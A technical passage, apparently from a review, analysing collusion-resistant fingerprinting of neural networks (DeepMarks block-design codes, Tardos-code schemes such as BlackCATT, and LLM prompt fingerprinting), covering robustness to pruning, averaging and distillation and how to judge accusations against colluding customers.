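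Random noise is a weak substitute for retraining. In a layer with 64 filters and 576 averaged weights, the averaging reduces independent noise eightfold. Each score then adds up 576 noisy numbers, so its typical error is about three times the noise in one weight. To shift a score by 0.15, the noise would have to be about 0.05 per weight, which is close to the size of the initial weights a standard method would give such a layer. Noise that strong would ruin most networks. Retraining can move many filters in the same direction, so that the changes don't cancel out, while keeping the network accurate. The 2018 test is therefore better evidence, although it doesn't show what happens when a customer retrains the network for a different task.

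Pruning sets a network's smallest weights to zero so that it takes less computation to run. Uchida and colleagues could read their 256-digit mark perfectly after pruning 65% of the layer, and after pruning 80% only two digits were wrong. Chen and colleagues report that they could read every codeword even after pruning 99.99% of the CIFAR-10 network's weights, and that they could still identify up to five colluders after pruning 99%. Accuracy on the original task began to fall when about 90% of the weights were pruned for CIFAR-10 and 95% for MNIST.

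These figures are hard to believe if the pruning applied to the marked layer, as the 2019 paper says it did. The layer that Uchida and colleagues used for their main tests has 36,864 weights. Pruning 99.99% of them leaves about four, which can't produce 31 separate scores of the right size. Even at 99%, each filter keeps fewer than six weights on average. Chen and colleagues retrained the remaining weights after pruning, but with the ordinary loss, which does nothing to restore a fingerprint. If they instead pruned the network as a whole, the marked layer may have kept a larger share of its weights than other layers did. The claim of an advantage over Uchida's method is also unfair, because a mark with 31 digits should survive more damage than one with 256 in the same layer.

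The 2019 paper adds an attack called overwriting, in which a customer who knows the method embeds a new fingerprint with their own secret matrices. When the customer used a different layer from the marked one, Chen and colleagues could still read the original codeword without errors. When the customer used the marked layer, an average of 6% of the digits were wrong on MNIST and 1% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the original task hardly changed in either case. When small groups of colluders overwrote the marked layer before averaging, the detection rate dropped sharply.

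The location of the mark is therefore an important secret. Chen and colleagues assume in their collusion tests that the colluders know it, but colluders who know it could overwrite the fingerprints as well as average their copies. The guarantee of finding up to five colluders would then no longer hold.

### More customers than signals

The main advantage of block designs is that they can serve more customers than there are signals. Chen and colleagues didn't test this, because their (13,4,1) and (31,6,1) codes both need as many signals as customers.

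In 2019, Chen and colleagues added results for a (133,11,1) code, but no (133,11,1) design exists, because it would need 159.6 blocks. They may have meant (133,12,1), which has 133 blocks and resilience 11. That code would need 133 signals for 133 customers, so it would again save no signals. The (16,4,1) design would have been enough for a first test.

Fine-tuning may limit the number of customers sooner than the code does. Reading a fingerprint took less than a thousandth of the time the network needed for its predictions. Embedding one by fine-tuning took 5.2% of the original training time on MNIST and 2.6% on CIFAR-10, and the seller has to repeat it for every customer. At the CIFAR-10 rate, embedding fingerprints for a thousand customers would take about as long as training the network 26 times, however few signals the code used. Chen and colleagues leave a way of embedding several customers'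 fingerprints together for future work.

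## Judging an accusation: where tracing fails

The main code in DeepMarks identifies up to five colluders exactly. But a seller who finds a leaked copy doesn't know how many customers contributed to it, in what proportions, or what they did to the weights afterwards. Before accusing anyone, the seller has to judge from the fingerprint read from the copy whether the guarantee applies.

### Too many colluders

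At every signal in the (7,3,1) code, at least one of customers 1, 2 and 3 has a 0, so averaging their copies gives the reading 0000000. Customers 1, 4 and 5 produce the same reading. Only a 1 in the reading can clear anybody, so all seven customers stay under suspicion. Of the 35 possible groups of three, 28 leave one signal at 1, which clears three customers and leaves the three colluders and one innocent customer under suspicion. Any three of those four would have given the same reading.

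The seller can recognise this failure by counting suspects. If every digit is correct, striking out never clears a colluder, so a list of K or fewer suspects means that K or fewer customers colluded. The guarantee then applies, and everyone on the list is guilty. The seller doesn't have to assume in advance that the group was small. A longer list may include innocent customers, but if a signal reads 0 and only one suspect on the list has a 0 there, that suspect must have colluded.

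Tracing gets worse gradually as the number of colluders grows. With the (31,6,1) code, six colluders chosen at random leave an average of 0.7 innocent customers under suspicion, and ten leave about nine of the 21 innocent customers under suspicion. Twenty colluders almost always produce all zeros.

Chen and colleagues report that DeepMarks' detection rate falls once there are more than five colluders and settles at 19.35%, which is 6/31. When several groups of customers could have produced a reading, they average the detection rate over those groups. The smallest groups that produce an all-zero reading consist of the six customers who have a 0 at a particular signal. There are 31 such groups, one for each signal, and each customer belongs to six of them, so a group contains on average 6/31 of the true colluders, whoever they are. Chen and colleagues don't say that they counted only the smallest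 groups, but counting every group that fits would give a rate above 50%.

A seller who accused six of the 31 customers at random would catch colluders at the same rate, 6/31 or 19.35%. Innocent customers would face the same risk, so the false accusation rate should also settle at 19.35%. Chen and colleagues report that it rises and then levels off, but they give the value only in a plot. They also say the (31,6,1) code detects more colluders than the (13,4,1) code for any given group size. By this reasoning, that can't hold for very large groups, where the smaller code should settle at 4/13, or about 31%, for both colluders and innocent customers.

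An all-zero reading does not justify accusing anyone, and it could even come from a network that was never marked. The scores behind the digits help to show whether the network was marked. Every (31,6,1) codeword has 25 ones and six zeros, so the 31 scores of a properly marked copy average 19/31, or 0.61. Combining copies by averaging, in any proportions, does not change this figure. If every digit reads 0 but the scores average about 0.61, the copy probably came from a large group of the seller's customers.

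### Noise and misread digits

Counting suspects works only if the digits are read correctly, which gets harder as more users collude. The gap between a score of 1 and the next possible score, (K − 2)/K for K colluders, is 1 when two users collude but 0.4 when five do. The (31,6,1) code also spreads its energy over more signals than the (7,3,1) code, so it needs about 28 times as much energy to keep the same ratio of gap to noise when each code faces the largest group it can identify.

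Trappe and colleagues simulated the resulting errors in 2002 with the (16,4,1) code. The host was a list of 10,000 random numbers, which the detector did not subtract, so the host itself acted as the noise. They averaged the copies of three randomly chosen customers and ran 2,000 trials at each fingerprint strength, from about 0.3% of the host's energy up to 100%. They tried thresholds at 90%, 70% and 50% of the score expected for a 1. When the fingerprint has 3% of the host's energy, their set-up implies these error rates:

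| Threshold | Scores of 1 misread as 0 | Scores of 1/3 misread as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 9% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 23% |

False 1s clear colluders, and Trappe and colleagues accordingly found that the highest threshold kept the most colluders on the list of suspects, along with the most innocents. Oddly, they also found that at this threshold fewer innocents stayed under suspicion when the fingerprint was extremely weak than when it was slightly stronger. The extra false 1s were clearing innocents and colluders alike, so a short list of suspects can result from a bad reading.

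To guard against this, the seller can check that the AND of the suspects' codewords matches the whole reading. In the (7,3,1) code, customers 6 and 7 together should give 1100000. If the seller misreads the third digit as 1, striking out clears customer 6 and leaves only customer 7. But customer 7's codeword, 1110001, ends in 1 and the reading ends in 0, so the check fails.

For a block design with λ = 1, this check and the limit of K suspects together catch any single misread digit, as long as no more than K customers colluded. They do so because the correct readings for two different groups of up to K customers differ in at least two places. If neither group contains the other, each has a member whose block includes a point that the other group doesn't cover. If one group contains the other, the smaller has at most k − 2 members, which leaves at least two points of an extra member's block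 uncovered.

Two misread digits can get past both checks. If the seller misreads the second digit of 1100000 as 0 and the fifth as 1, the result is 1000100, which is the correct reading for customers 5 and 6, but customer 5 is innocent.

Published tests give little evidence of how often this happens in practice. Liu and colleagues got an error-free reading from a compressed photograph, but only for one group of colluders and one image.

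### Unequal shares and other mixtures

Suppose two customers average their copies unequally, and the minor contributor's share is a. For a signal where only the minor contributor has a 0, the score is (1 − a) − a = 1 − 2a. DeepMarks reads any score above 0.85 as a 1, so if a is less than 7.5%, it reads exactly the main contributor's codeword, and the seller finds what looks like a lone leaker. The same limit applies to a minor contributor in a larger group. If the scores are otherwise exact and the group has no more than K members, unequal shares don't put innocent customers under suspicion, because a signal where every colluder has a 1 still scores 1.

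This false reading passes both checks, but it shows in the scores. With the (31,6,1) code and a 5% share, five scores would be 0.9 instead of 1, and another five −0.9 instead of −1. Only one customer's codeword fits that pattern, so the seller can identify the second person too if the noise is low enough. A higher threshold would also reveal smaller shares, but more genuine 1s would be misread. The main contributor has little reason to agree to this. *BlackCATT* uses equal shares in its experiments partly because a weighted average always exposes one of the colluders more.

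Colluders can also take different parts of the product from different copies. Trappe and colleagues state that their approach also suits this kind of collusion in multimedia, though they simulate only averaging. In DeepMarks, if the colluders copied whole layers from different customers' models, the marked layer would carry a single customer's fingerprint, and the seller would find only that customer.

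The resilience proof doesn't cover nonlinear mixtures. Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, tried three alternatives to averaging on pairs of image generators. Each time, the mark they extracted matched each colluder's in about 75% of its digits, about the same as after averaging. Their marks are random strings, so this shows how much of a mark survives such mixtures, but not whether a block-design code would still identify a colluder.

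### Altered weights

Leakers can also change the weights, whether or not they collude. Independent tests of robustness to such changes are less encouraging than the DeepMarks papers. Lukas and colleagues compared marking schemes, including DeepMarks, and concluded that none was robust in practice.

*ZK-Trace* (Karim, Raichur and colleagues, 2026) tested several schemes against distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the leaked one. Distillation erased every mark placed in the weights. The new network learns its own weights, and training does not push it to reproduce a pattern that has almost no effect on the old network's answers.

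Karim and colleagues also tested collusion against a scheme they describe as part of the DeepMarks family, and it produced false accusations while their own scheme produced none. They criticise DeepMarks for assuming exact readings and for having no bound on false accusations when the number of colluders is arbitrary. Both criticisms are fair, because DeepMarks's guarantee lapses if there are too many colluders or too many wrong digits.

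A ruined mark should usually give a reading that fits nobody, but the chance of a coincidental match depends heavily on the code. The (7,3,1) code has 28 groups of one or two customers and 128 possible readings. If the damage set every digit by a fair coin flip, the seller would find a matching group 22% of the time. For the (31,6,1) code, with 206,367 groups of up to five, the figure is about one in 10,000. Real damage is unlikely to be this random, so these are not false accusation rates, but they do show that a very small code is unsafe even if it has enough codewords for all the customers.

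The seller can also check the scores, which average 0.61 in an undamaged (31,6,1) copy. If the colluders used equal shares, each score in such a copy is close to one of a few possible values. If the scores are scattered between those values, the seller needs to investigate further before naming anyone, even if the copy's digits fit a group.

### How newer schemes handle these limits

*BlackCATT* is designed for federated learning, in which several data owners train a shared model without pooling their data. Each owner receives a marked copy, and the tracer reads the mark from the copy's answers to 250 test images. The marks use a version of the Tardos code, which doesn't require every digit to be correct.

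In its main tests on finished models, the scheme caught at least one member of every pair of colluders. With groups of five, it missed no groups on one network and 54% of them on the other. After the colluders also pruned and fine-tuned the merged model, detection remained likely for up to three colluders on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. Copies taken early in training were much harder to trace. When the tracer used the final test images on copies from round 250 of 1,500, pairs escaped 72% of the time on one network and every time on the other.

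*BlackCATT* also measures false accusations directly. This matters because the method adjusts the test images during training, which may break an assumption behind the Tardos code's error bound. With the permitted rate set at one in a million, no false accusations occurred, but the experiments were far too small to confirm a rate that low. The paper therefore raised the permitted rate to 10%. At that setting, the tracer accused an innocent owner in at most 4.2% of collusion tests and accused someone in 8.4% of tests on unrelated models, both within the limit.

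Karim and colleagues also use Tardos codes, for a classifier that ten stations share to detect interference with satellite navigation. They limit the chance of naming an innocent station in an investigation to one in a thousand. They also developed a mark in the network's internal features, which survived distillation in all 20 runs when the new network copied those features, but disappeared when it copied only the answers. The mark reduced accuracy by 4.8 percentage points on the navigation task and 6.1 on CIFAR-10.

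In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) train each copy of a model to give unusual responses to secret prompts. They assign each prompt to each copy at random with probability 0.243. Their colluders run their copies side by side, rather than averaging the weights, and suppress any response that only some of the copies give. The defence therefore relies on prompts that all the colluders' copies share. Three colluders have about 29 of 2,048 prompts in common, and an innocent customer's copy would contain only about seven of those. The seller gives each copy a point for every matching response and accuses the customer whose copy scores highest.

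This rule always produces a name, so the seller first needs separate evidence that the suspect model is theirs. The number of prompts that guarantees detection also grows very quickly with the size of the group. In the formula Nasery and colleagues prove, going from three colluders to five multiplies that number by about 770. They argue that large groups are impractical because running K models takes K times as much compute. That argument doesn't apply to colluders who average their weights into a single model, which takes no more compute to run than one copy. Fine-tuning also limits tracing. In a test with 1,024 prompts in one model, 77% still worked after fine-tuning. Nasery and colleagues leave the combination of fine-tuning and collusion for future work.

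Fei and colleagues try to prevent collusion by making the combined model unusable, though their method doesn't identify who colluded. They rearrange and rescale some of the weights differently in each customer's copy, without changing the images that copy produces. Averaging two copies then mixes weights that no longer correspond. The averaged model scored 79.5 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, compared with 23.6 without the protection. Even mixing in 10% of a second copy severely damaged the images.

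| Scheme | How marks are assigned | Colluders tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasery and colleagues | Random subsets of prompts, 2,048 copies | 3 | Near-perfect detection of at least one colluder with more than 2,048 prompts |
| *BlackCATT* | Tardos code, 20 copies in the main tests | 2 and 5 | No pairs missed; 0% or 54% of groups of five missed |
| Karim and colleagues | Tardos code, 10 stations | 2 | 712 of 720 mixtures traced, no innocent station named |
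| Fei and colleagues | Random 48-digit strings | 2 to 20 | Merged models unusable, colluders not traced |

None of these four schemes uses a block design, and only Karim and colleagues compare theirs with one of the DeepMarks type. One reason for not using block designs may be that marks in a model's output don't average as predictably as marks in its weights. Fei and colleagues' 75% match would be expected if the digits on which two colluders agreed survived and the others came out at random. A block-design code works badly on such a reading, because each random 1 wrongly clears a colluder. A Tardos code can handle random digits, but it needs a far longer mark. For two colluders and a one-in-a-thousand chance of accusing a given innocent customer, Tardos's original formula requires about 2,800 digits, while the marks that Fei and colleagues use have 48.
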